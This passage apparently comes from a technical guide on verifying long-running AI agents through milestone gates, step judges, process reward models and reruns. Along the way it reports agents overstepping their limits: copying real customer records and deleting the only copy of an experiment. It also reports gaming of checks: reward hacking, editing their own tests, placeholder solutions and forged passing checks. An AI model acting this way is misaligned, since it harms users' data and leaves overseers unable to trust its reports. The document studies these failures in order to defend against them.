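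Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to a learner that explores and gathers its own runs. Results are again enough when a similar coverage measure is small. But they also construct a problem in which, even with only two steps, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the reward function when only the total reward is available, and quadratically when the reward for each step is available.

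Emadi's *The Critical Horizon* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about long processes. It models each run as a chain of simple states, such as "sound" and "flawed", where each state depends only on the one before. The final result is a pass or a fail that depends only on the last state. Each step preserves at most a share $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good earlier step and a bad one. If the difference is $\Delta^2$ right after step $t$ of an $H$-step run, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ remains in the final result.

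With two states and a chance $s$ of switching between them at each step, $\eta$ is $(1-2s)^2$. A 4% chance of switching gives an $\eta$ of about 0.85. Repairing an error is one kind of switch, so repairs make a final check more attractive but also make it harder to learn about early steps from the final result.

With $n$ runs, the earliest step that the results can say much about is roughly this many steps before the end:

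$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

Emadi's main example is a 50-stage semiconductor process with 10,000 test wafers and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. If $\eta = 0.85$, the horizon is $\ln(2000)/\ln(1/0.85)$, or about 47 stages. Final testing then can't cover the earliest stages, so the factory needs at least one intermediate inspection. If $\eta = 0.90$, the horizon is 72 stages and final testing may be enough.

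With $\eta = 0.85$, the formula gives a minimum of about 17,000 wafers when a signal has to survive all 50 stages. An inspection halfway through cuts the distance to 25 stages and the minimum to about 290 wafers. For a 100-stage process with only final testing, the minimum would be about 57 million.

Running the process many times from the same point helps less than it seems to. If the results of $W$ such runs have correlation $\rho$, they are worth only

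$$\frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 for a language model solving grade-school mathematics problems, which makes ten runs worth fewer than two.

The two theories conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jia and colleagues assume that $C$ stays small, while Emadi argues that it grows exponentially in long processes where any step can fail. There is little evidence that real agents lose information at Emadi's rate, because the direct tests used simulated chains built to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

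Both theories are about learning from many runs rather than catching an error in one. If a mistake breaks the patch, a good test suite will reject it whether the mistake came at step 3 or step 43. They matter to a team that wants to use a log of passes and failures to work out which stage of its process is at fault.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what followed

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave more practical reasons for relying on results in its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on whether its final answers were right. The company had tried process reward models but dropped them, partly because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or tell whether a given step was correct. Labeling steps automatically wasn't accurate enough, and there were too many to label by hand. Training against a learned reward model also led to reward hacking, where a model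 learns to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computing in its training.

Later work has weakened the objection about labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to judge mathematical solutions. The model reasons about a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, then predicts whether the final answer is correct. It is rewarded only for the final prediction, but its step labels also improve, because finding a wrong step helps it predict that the answer is wrong. After training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome, its score for finding the first error on ProcessBench, a standard mathematics test, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Fan and colleagues expect the method to work less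 well where knowing which steps are right doesn't settle whether the task succeeded, which is common in agent work.

### What a final check can miss

An agent can reach a correct result through steps nobody would have allowed. Suppose the agent copies real customer records into a test file to reproduce the timestamp bug, then later deletes the file. The patch passes every test, and a reviewer who sees only the patch won't know about the copying. A verifier that reads the trajectory may catch it, but only after it has happened.

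Other side effects outlast the run. The agent may leave a paid server running or change a setting that other teams share. Comparing the environment before and after the run will reveal changed files and database entries. A sent message may leave no trace there, so the team also needs a log of outgoing requests.

Some results are too large to review in full. Suppose a report contains 200 factual claims and a reviewer has time to trace 20 of them, chosen at random, to their sources. If one claim is wrong, the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding it, and a second reviewer who traces 20 other claims raises that only to 20%. If five are wrong, one reviewer has about a 41% chance of finding at least one. Software can recompute every figure in a spreadsheet, but checking most claims in a report requires reading the source.

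When a final check rejects the work, it is often hard to tell where the failure began. A failed test may identify the broken function, but not the misreading that led the agent to write it that way. Automated diagnosis is still unreliable. On a benchmark of agent runs, Fan and colleagues' best model found the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7% before training. That model has only 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

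Scoring a run at each step doesn't clearly show where it failed either. Kwok and colleagues scored partial trajectories on Terminal-Bench V2 and measured how steadily the score rose from step to step, where 1 means it never fell. The average was 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones. The failed runs mostly appeared to be making progress, so a designer would often find no point where the score turned down.

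## Setting milestone gates with acceptance criteria

A milestone gate tests an intermediate product while it is still small enough to review and before later stages are built on its defects. The spacing formulas give a rough distance between checks. Overhead changes little near the best distance, so a designer can move each check to a nearby point where the agent has finished something that can be judged.

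### Where to divide a task

Most long tasks yield some of these intermediate products:

| Product | What a gate can test | What it can't test yet |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed interpretation | Whether worked examples match what the user wants | Whether the agent can build it |
| Plan | Whether it covers every requirement, and whether each stage produces what the next one needs | Whether the stages will work |
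| Working component | How it behaves when it runs | Whether it fits components that don't exist yet |
| Completed data migration | Counts, totals and records, compared with the old data | Faults that appear only in daily use |

A gate works best where the agent has produced a stable artifact, such as a file or a database, that the next stage will use as is. A verifier should be able to observe how the artifact behaves, and the verdict shouldn't depend on unfinished work. Returning to that point should also take little time and compute.

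In the timestamp example, the point between the two edits is a poor place for a gate. The serializer already writes the new format but the parser can't read it yet, so a test that writes a timestamp and reads it back will fail even if the first edit is right. After both edits, the same test shows whether the parser can read what the serializer writes. The agent could also start by changing the parser to read both formats. The code would then work after each edit, so a gate could go after either one.

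In OpenAI's planning template for coding agents, which Morph reproduces, each milestone must be independently verifiable and advance the overall goal, and acceptance criteria should describe observable behaviour.

### Writing the criteria

Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a service that grades agents' work, contrasts the criterion "The data looks good" with "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". A grader can test the second, but a file with every price set to zero would pass. A better criterion would require the prices to match those in the source.

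The person who needs the result should decide what counts as success. A model can then draft the detailed criteria, and Anthropic suggests first giving it an example of good work to analyse. Someone still has to review the draft. Dantas and colleagues report that when models translated requirements into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning. Criteria in plain English are probably easier to get right, but they can also test the wrong thing. One check is to apply them to a good example and a deliberately broken one. If both pass, the criteria need more work.

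A stage's acceptance criteria should be final before it begins, or the agent can treat whatever it has produced as the target. The overall goal can be settled at the start of the run, and the details of each stage can be settled just before it begins.

Criteria should also state what evidence a pass requires. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a guide to the same Anthropic service, warn that a grading model tends to approve everything. A grader told to check that a report covers a subject can find a paragraph on it and approve the report without opening a source. They recommend requiring concrete evidence for each pass, such as a page the grader fetched or a formula it traced. They also advise ruling out likely shortcuts in advance and listing what the grader should ignore, so that it doesn't reject work over style.

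In one example, an agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The task asked for a named operator's finances, but the acceptance criterion was stricter. It required the profit or loss from the operator's most recent annual or quarterly report, cited to the official filing with the US financial regulator. The grader rejected the first draft partly because it cited a news article for this figure. The second draft cited a press release that the company had filed with the regulator, which the grader also rejected. The third draft passed about 13 minutes after the start.

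Even this grader seems to have missed a fault. The run took place in May 2026, when the annual report for 2025 should have been available, but the approved draft gave the operator's loss for 2024. The criterion required the most recent report but didn't require the grader to show that no later one existed.

A gate needs three possible outcomes:

- **Pass.** The run saves the product together with the criteria and the evidence, and the next stage starts from that saved state.
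- **Fail.** The agent receives the failed criterion and the evidence, and tries again within a fixed number of attempts.
- **Inconclusive.** The check reached no verdict, perhaps because a test server crashed. The next stage has to wait, but the agent shouldn't change the work, because nothing has shown a fault in it. Someone should repair the check and run it again on the same product.

Anthropic's service allows three rounds of grading by default and 20 at most. It returns a separate result when the criteria don't apply to the product, for example because they contradict the task description. The session goes idle whether the work has passed or the agent has run out of attempts, so a program that starts the next stage has to check the result first.

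### A database migration with three gates

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to move 1.2 million orders to a new database. The old database stores prices in dollars, such as 19.99, and times in the shop's local time. The new one stores prices in whole cents and times in universal time. The old database stays in use until the agent has passed all three gates.

| Gate | Vague criterion | Testable criterion |
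|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpretation | The agent understands the data | Every old column has a destination or a reason for dropping it, and the shop's data manager has confirmed the new values for 20 real orders |
| 2. Migration script | The script works and has good tests | On a fresh copy of the old data, the script converts the 20 orders exactly as confirmed, lists any order it can't convert, and changes nothing if it runs a second time |
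| 3. Completed migration | All the data moved successfully | The new database contains every order, every field matches an independent conversion, monthly totals agree to the cent, and the order and refund pages work |

**Gate 1** tests a document. A short program can compare it with the list of columns in the old database, but a person should choose the 20 orders to include awkward cases, such as a refund, a cancelled order and an order with no email address. One should come from the hour that repeats when the clocks go back in autumn. That order has two possible universal times, and the old data doesn't show which is right, so the manager has to choose a rule. Changing the rule at this point only means editing one line of the document.

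**Gate 2** uses the 20 confirmed orders as expected answers. Suppose the script multiplies each price by 100 and drops any fraction. Computers usually store 19.99 as a binary approximation, so the product comes out slightly under 1,999 and the script records 1,998 cents. If one of the 20 orders has that price, the gate will catch the error. The second run matters because a migration that stops halfway has to restart, and a carelessly written script would then copy some orders twice.

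**Gate 3** can catch the same error if none of the 20 orders had such a price. A count of orders would pass, since every order arrived, but the monthly totals would be a cent short for each affected order. Comparing the orders one by one would also show which are wrong, as long as the comparison doesn't reuse the agent's conversion code, which would repeat the mistake. The comparison should cover every order, because a random sample of 1,000 would miss a fault that affects 1,200 of the 1.2 million orders about 37% of the time. If the comparison crashes after 900,000 orders, the result is inconclusive even if all of those matched.

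The third gate comes before the shop switches to the new database because, until then, the agent can simply delete the new copy and start again. After the switch, customers place orders in the new database, and going back would mean moving those orders too.

OpenAI's guide to modernising old code with its Codex agent prepares for this kind of comparison at the start by setting up files that describe the code to change, the new system and exactly how to check that behaviour hasn't regressed.

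### Anthropic's harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its progress and controls when it starts and stops. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described one for projects too long for a single session. Without it, agents tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context halfway, or saw some progress from earlier sessions and declared the job done.

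The first session turns the user's request into a list of features, each with test steps and initially marked as failing. For a copy of Anthropic's chat site, the list had more than 200 features. Every later session starts with a basic test of the whole application, such as sending a chat message and checking for a reply. The agent then chooses one failing feature, builds it, tries it in a browser and marks it as passing. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave no figures for how much this helped. A weakness of the design is that the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes.

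Anthropic's next design separates those jobs. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a planner that expands a short prompt into a specification, a generator that builds one feature at a time, and an evaluator that tests each feature. Before coding starts, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator challenges excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases, according to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026). The two exchange files until they agree on a contract.

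The evaluator then uses the running application as a customer would. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the stage fails if any score is below the minimum, even if the others are high.

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The harness's contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. By Anthropic's figures, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its game didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, though one level had a wall too high to jump. The comparison covered only one request, and the harness also had a planner and cost 22 times as much, so we can't tell how much of the improvement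 came from the gates.

The evaluator also needed a lot of work. Early versions found real faults, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. Rajasekaran read the logs, found verdicts a person would have disagreed with, and revised the evaluator's instructions over several rounds.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the separate stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. Building a music program this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button recorded nothing. It couldn't judge the music because Claude can't hear.

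This change fits the spacing rule, which puts checks further apart for agents that make fewer errors. A team should therefore review its gates whenever it changes models. Rajasekaran's first attempt to simplify the harness removed so much at once that it was hard to tell which parts mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users of Claude Opus 5 to delete old instructions that tell the model to verify its work, because it does so anyway and the instructions make it check too much. That advice concerns a model checking itself, so it isn't a reason to remove a separate verifier.

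### VReAct and its pilot

The Anthropic harnesses send failed work back to the agent that built it, but sometimes the fault lies in the plan. In VReAct, Afoud and Wu borrow an older idea from software engineering, the V-model, which pairs each level of design with a test of the same scope:

| Level of specification | Paired check | Where a rejection sends the run |
|---|---|---|
| The user's requirements | Acceptance: does the final result meet the request? | Back to the requirements |
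| The division into subtasks | Integration: do the results fit together? | Back to the division into subtasks |
| A single step | Unit: did the step return what it should? | Back to that step |

For example, if the two timestamp edits break older tests, the integration check fails. The agent then goes back to the agreement between the two files and redoes only the edits that depend on it. The agent has a limited number of attempts at each level. When they run out, it stops, keeps the accepted work and reports which check failed.

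The pilot's 47 runs covered only five questions, far too few to show that this works. Agents without checks answered none of their questions, while agents with checks but no planner answered eight out of ten. However, the second round of runs exactly repeated the first, so this amounts to four questions out of five. The checked agents also had a rule against repeating the same action, which alone might have prevented the loops that ended many of the unchecked runs.

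Afoud and Wu didn't build the integration check, the part closest to a milestone gate, because their questions produced nothing to assemble. Without that check, runs that carried out a plan got 1 of 12 answers right, compared with 12 of 15 for runs without a plan. Adding a model to judge the plans didn't help. It rejected all five, in effect because they didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do.

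### How gates fail

A gate can give a false sense of progress in several ways:

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria reward appearance | Nearly everything passes first time, then fails in use | Test behaviour and require evidence |
| The agent edits its own criteria | Tests change or disappear along with the work | Keep the criteria where the agent can't write |
| Later changes make a pass stale | Something that passed earlier now fails | Run earlier tests again at later gates |
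| Parts pass but don't fit together | Separate tests pass and the first joint test fails | Agree on interfaces early and test the combination |
| Gates lock in a poor plan | The agent keeps adding workarounds to meet the plan | Let the agent ask to reopen an earlier gate |

Testing behaviour is a good defence against polished, empty work, but an agent can still write code that handles only the tested cases. Anthropic recommends telling Claude to implement a general solution and to report any test that seems wrong. Hiding some test cases from the agent is a stronger precaution. In the migration, the manager could confirm 30 orders and show the agent only 20.

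Anthropic's protection against agents editing the criteria is fairly weak. Anthropic tells the agent that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, and stores the feature list as JSON, a structured data format that models were less likely to overwrite than ordinary text. Prabaker and Wilson also prefer JSON in their talk, but the format doesn't prevent an agent from making destructive edits. A team can keep the master copy of the criteria outside the agent's workspace and have the gate use it. If a criterion is wrong, the agent can propose a change for someone else to approve.

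Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project in which stale passes became a serious problem. In early 2026, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic tests that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing code, but breakage remained frequent when the agents tried to improve the compiler further. Later edits seldom broke working features in the much shorter FeatureArc tasks, so the danger probably grows with project length.

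Repeating every old test at every gate can be slow. Carlini's agents had a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could recognise a new failure. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests. It also helps to record which version passed. If the shop's manager changes a conversion rule after the second gate, that pass no longer applies and the script has to go through the gate again.

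The compiler project also had parts that worked separately but failed together. To find faults in the compiled Linux kernel, Carlini compiled most of its files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the second group, and the agents could narrow it down by moving files between groups. After they fixed the faults in individual files, some pairs of files still failed together, and finding them required testing combinations.

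Some mismatches take less computation to find. In the lookup about the Italian navigator, the second step returned a person but the third expected a region. Afoud and Wu point out that simply comparing the two types would have stopped the run there without calling a model. The comparison wouldn't catch a wrong person where the next step expected a person.

The more detail a team fixes at the start, the more likely its gates are to enforce a bad decision. Prabaker and Wilson report that Anthropic's early feature lists, with hundreds of entries, could force later sessions to implement mistaken designs. The later planner describes what to deliver and leaves most technical decisions to the contract for each stage. The evaluator can also ask for a fresh start when the work stops improving. In one run, the generator abandoned a polished museum website in the tenth round and rebuilt it as rooms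 that visitors could walk through.

Suppose the document approved at the first gate of the migration gives each order one delivery address. While writing the script, the agent discovers that 3% of orders went to two addresses. It should report the conflict and ask to reopen the first gate, even though dropping the second address would meet the approved criteria and keep the order count and monthly totals correct. The manager can then change the rule and confirm a few two-address orders as test cases, which the script must convert correctly to pass the second gate.

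## Judging a single step before its consequences are known

A check on a single step usually has less evidence to go on than a milestone gate, which waits until the agent has finished something testable. Suppose an agent looking for the timestamp bug opens the project's calendar module. Until the agent acts on what it read, a reviewer can't tell whether it is wasting time or ruling out a possible cause, as a careful engineer would.

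A sound action can fail, for example if the agent runs the right test while the test server is down. A wrong assumption can look reasonable. If the agent reads the serializer and wrongly concludes that the parser needs no change, no error message appears, and the next ten steps may follow logically from the mistake. Whether a step is correct can also depend on later steps. For example, writing a timezone offset as "+0200" is fine if the agent then makes the parser accept that form.

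Even a clear mistake may not matter much. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then presses the back button. They conclude that an agent's actions, unlike the steps in a mathematical solution, are not clearly correct or incorrect.

### Four questions about a step

Asking whether a step was good combines at least four questions:

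| Question | What it asks | A step that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it valid? | Was it right, given what the agent knew at the time? | Concluding from a search that crashed that no other file uses timestamps |
| Does it make progress? | Is the task closer to completion than before? | Reading the serializer a third time |
| Does it leave success likely? | Will the agent probably finish the task from here? | Polishing a fix based on a misread bug report |
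| Is it permitted? | Is it within the agent's authority, without needless harm? | Copying real customer records into a test file |

The judgment of a single step can depend on the criterion used. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The deletion advanced the task and left the agent likely to succeed, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. But the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation.

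A designer should therefore decide what each check is meant to determine. Only whether an action is permitted must always be determined before the agent takes it.

### Rules and tool feedback

Rules work best for validity and permission. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, extract explicit items from a run, such as a calculation, a citation or a version of some code. Their verifiers then recompute the calculation, look for the cited passage in the source, or rerun the developer's tests on that version. The score for item $c_j$ is

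$$v_j = V(c_j;\, \xi_j),$$

where $\xi_j$ contains the task conditions and records that the check needs. Nothing else affects the score, so an agent can't raise it by writing more persuasive reasoning around the item. If a required record is missing, the check fails.

Xu and colleagues stress that a passed check shows only that the tested property holds. For example, a check may confirm that a passage appears in the source the agent cited, even though that source is about the wrong navigator.

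Tool feedback, such as a failed test or an error message, can reveal a mistake without an extra verifier. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, agents failed to notice 76% of first mistakes through their own reasoning, yet they still solved the task 72% of the time. The researchers attribute this success to tests and error messages. On command-line tasks, where such feedback was poorer, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. These comparisons use smaller samples than the rest of the study.

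Rules about permission are useful, but an agent can easily get around them by accident. An audit of the same runs found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. A search for suspicious patterns in the text missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Whether an agent may delete a directory depends on its contents, which the command doesn't show.

### A model that reads the run

A language model can judge questions that rules don't cover, and several benchmarks now measure how well. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 trajectories from five models on research questions, tool use and simulated customer service. People labelled all 8,509 of the agents' actions:

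- **+1** for a correct step that advances the task.
- **0** for a reasonable step with little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1** for a wrong or harmful step, such as repeating a failed action without changing anything.

After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The labels therefore mix validity with progress, and a sensible step can get −1 because it depends on an earlier error.

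Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767. They could see labels from three models while they worked, which might have raised their agreement. A separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking turned on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and found the first error in 65.8% of runs. Judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they tended to call correct. As with the calendar module, the value of a search often becomes clear only when the agent uses what it found.

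Judges do much worse on long runs. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and biology, and released 1,423 of them as a benchmark called Traverse. They count a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available then, and leads away from a solution, so merely reading a file is never an error. Annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

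*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) presents a more elaborate judge for coding runs that have already failed. The judge reads the failed test, guesses which phase of the work went wrong, and then investigates the run, opening tool results as needed. On 102 failed runs, it found the decisive error 52.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the best existing method. A different underlying model raised its rate to 55.9%.

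| Test | Average steps per run | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Best judge's score for the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | 9 | 0.77 | 65.8% |
| Traverse, biology | 10 | 0.73 | 63.2% |
| Traverse, software | 28 | 0.73 | 26.8% |
| Traverse, command line | 33 | 0.73 | 32.3% |
| TrajAudit | 52 | 0.78 | 55.9% |

The scores aren't directly comparable. AgentProcessBench gives credit when a run has no errors and the judge finds none, while the other benchmarks score only failed runs. TrajAudit's judge is also told which test failed. Allowing a margin of three steps raises GPT-5.5's software score on Traverse from 21.9% to 48.7%.

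In all of these tests, the judge could read what happened after each step, which isn't possible when judging a step as the run happens. In *Failure as a Process*, the monitor that read partial runs caught fewer than 29% of failures.

Even with hindsight, early errors are hard to find. TrajAudit's accuracy was 19–26%, depending on the model, for errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54–57% for errors near the middle. When it named the wrong step, that step came after the actual error 81% of the time, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. An agent that starts from a bad plan never visibly changes from right to wrong behaviour, so the judge tends to pick the step where the plan's effects first show. Decisive errors usually come early, so this weakness affects many of them.

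The choice of model also changes the kind of mistake a judge makes. On Traverse's software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed runs, but its reported precision implies a false alarm rate of about 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32%, with a false alarm rate of about 17%. A team that changes its judge's model should measure both rates again.

### Process reward models for agents

A process reward model gives each step a number, which makes it easy to compare several possible actions. For agents, Xi and colleagues replace correctness with two quantities, promise and progress. Promise is the chance that the agent will eventually succeed after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, written $Q(s_t,a_t)$. Progress is how much the action improves on the agent's average chance from that state, $V(s_t)$:

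$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t).$$

If the environment is predictable and the only reward comes at the end, $V(s_t)$ equals the promise of the previous step. Progress is then simply the change in promise:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a web agent has to log in before it can post a comment. Going to the login page takes it away from the comment box but might raise its chance of success, or promise, from 0.40 to 0.60, so the step's progress is 0.20. If the agent then closes an advert, its promise stays at 0.60 and the step's progress is zero. A model that scored only promise would rate the two steps equally, because both end at 0.60.

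AgentPRM is trained to predict both, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Q + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_A.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_Q$ is the squared error in promise, $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the squared error in its change from step to step, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. To avoid rerunning the agent many times from every step, Xi and colleagues estimate the training labels from the final result and the model's own predictions for neighbouring steps. This takes less computation, but errors in those predictions can get into the labels.

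Progress and promise both measure movement towards the score, so neither measures whether a step is permitted. Deleting the experiment's directory would probably have scored well on both. Promise also depends on the agent, because a stronger agent may recover from a state where a weaker one would almost certainly fail.

Rahman and colleagues trained their own small verifier, Scout, on human labels of correct and incorrect steps instead. Most steps are correct, so a verifier can do fairly well by approving everything. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps it accepts and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps it catches. Averaging the two would give 0.5 to a verifier that approves every step. On failed runs, Scout's training therefore rewards the product,

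$$R_c \times R_i,$$

which is zero in that case. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct steps and catches 60% of incorrect ones gets 0.57. With 4 billion parameters, Scout found first mistakes in coding and command-line runs more accurately than the much larger general models it was compared with. It could also locate mistakes in biology runs, which were not in its training data.

Human labels are expensive, and Fan and colleagues avoid them by training only on outcomes. The three small models they trained found the first error in 42–44% of AgentProcessBench runs before training and 45–49% after, which is still well below the best general judge.

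### Rerunning the agent from a partial run

The chance of success after a step can also be measured. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restore a run to the state it was in after step $t$ and let the same agent finish it many times. The share of these reruns that succeed estimates

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B-t \text{ steps left}),$$

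where $h_t$ is the history up to that point and $B$ is the limit on steps. The loss at step $t$ is $\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. Over a failed run, the losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start.

Suppose that 15 of 20 runs succeed when the agent starts the timestamp task from the beginning, and 12 of 20 succeed when it starts from the state just before step 9. At step 9 the agent decides that the parser needs no change, and only 3 of 20 runs succeed from the state after that decision. The step therefore lowers the chance of success from 60% to 15%. If the run ends in failure, the chance falls from 75% to zero overall, and this step accounts for 45 of those 75 percentage points, or 60% of the loss.

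With 20 reruns on each side, the standard error of the drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{20}} \approx 0.14.$$

The true drop is therefore probably between 0.18 and 0.72. The step almost certainly did harm, but the amount is unclear. If 9 of 20 had succeeded afterwards, the drop would be 0.15 with a standard error of 0.16, which could easily be chance. It would take about 90 reruns on each side of the step to distinguish a drop of that size from zero.

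Rerunning the agent to the end 20 times from the state before each step of a 46-step run takes 920 reruns. At 5 cents a step, those reruns cost about $1,080, compared with $2.30 for the original run.

Some earlier methods call a step good if any rerun from it succeeds. In the example, step 9 would count as good under this rule because three reruns succeeded. Fan and colleagues also object that a step isn't correct merely because a right answer is still possible after it.

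To limit the number of reruns, Shen and colleagues start with eight at every fifth step, then narrow in on large drops in the success rate and make 32 reruns on each side of the largest drop. This still took an average of 331 reruns per failed run, including 55 to test judges' labels. In simulations based on the measured results, the method found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 failed runs studied with the main agent, success became less likely over many steps, so no single step was to blame.

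The point of no return was easier to establish. Shen and colleagues define it as the first step at which they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 15%, provided this remains true at every later step. They found one in each of the 47 runs, a median of six steps after the largest drop.

Reruns also require an environment that a team can rebuild exactly, which wasn't possible for about a quarter of the runs in the study. A live task may have no test for grading the reruns, and each rerun of a task that sends emails would send them again. Reruns are therefore more useful for studying a sample of past runs than for checking a live one.

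They can also test judges. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, looked for the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs, using Traverse's definition. Of the 95 different steps they marked, 64 showed no drop in the chance of success. The models picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, while a human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 found at most one.

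The judges may still have been right about which steps were mistakes. A step can be invalid without causing a drop, because the agent usually repairs it. The largest drops often came when the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis during a step that was harmless in itself, such as reading a file. Edits made up 31% of the steps judges marked but only 6% of the steps with the largest drop. Even at the steps the human annotator labelled, there was no drop in 5 of the 10 cases measured.

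A judge's label is still a poor guide to where to restart. In a comparison based on the measured chances of success, restarting at the best point raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the judges labelled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the measured points, because it assumes that restarting at them never interrupts a run that would have succeeded.

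TrajAudit reports a more encouraging result from correcting the labelled step. Annotators replaced that step with a corrected version in 30 sampled runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. Human labels can therefore show where a correction would help, even if simply restarting from that step wouldn't.

### What a step judge should see

To assess a step, a judge needs the user's requirements, the agent's permissions, the action and its result, and any earlier decision the step relies on. For example, if an edit writes a timestamp's UTC offset as "+0200", the judge can't tell whether the edit is right without the agreed format and the code that will read the timestamp.

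If each step adds 1,500 tokens, a judge that rereads the entire history at every step of a 46-step run reads about 1.6 million tokens. Showing it only the latest five steps reduces this to 330,000, but from step 8 onward the judge can't see a wrong assumption made at step 3. A short list of the agent's decisions, with the evidence for each, could keep such assumptions visible.

Too much history can also make a judge less accurate. Tool results made up about three quarters of the text in the coding runs that TrajAudit studied. Its judge hid a step's results unless they contained a code change or a word such as "error". This hid the results of 95% of steps, and the judge later opened about a fifth of those. Without this hiding, its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 38.2%. However, hiding results increased token use from 86,000 to 138,000 per run, because the judge kept going back to open more.

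The judge should also rely mainly on observed effects, such as test output and changed files, rather than on what the agent writes. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports tests of frontier models, which indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Written reasoning can still help a judge find a bad plan before it affects any files.

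A judge with tools to gather its own evidence may still give a verdict that contradicts that evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested such judges with and without a cue that could bias their verdict. In 75% of the cases where the cue made Claude Opus 4.6's verdict worse, the model had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the cue. An agent's report that its fix works could have a similar effect. To reduce that risk, a verifier for the timestamp fix could write a timestamp, read it back and record the result before it sees the agent's report.

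## Deciding how often to check: what experiments have measured

Step judges miss errors and reject sound work, so formulas alone can't determine how often to use one. A few experiments have varied the frequency and measured the result. In the one closest to everyday agent work, which tested coding agents, looking for alternatives at about 3% of steps did at least as well as looking at every step, for a third of the cost. In another experiment, checking each of a million steps produced a perfect result.

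### Coding agents

SWE-Verifier, a system that Zou and colleagues built, uses a small model with 4 billion parameters to check each action before the agent takes it. The small model reads the history and the proposed action, then gives the action a score between 0 and 1. If the score meets a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes more actions, usually for a total of three, and the small model chooses among them.

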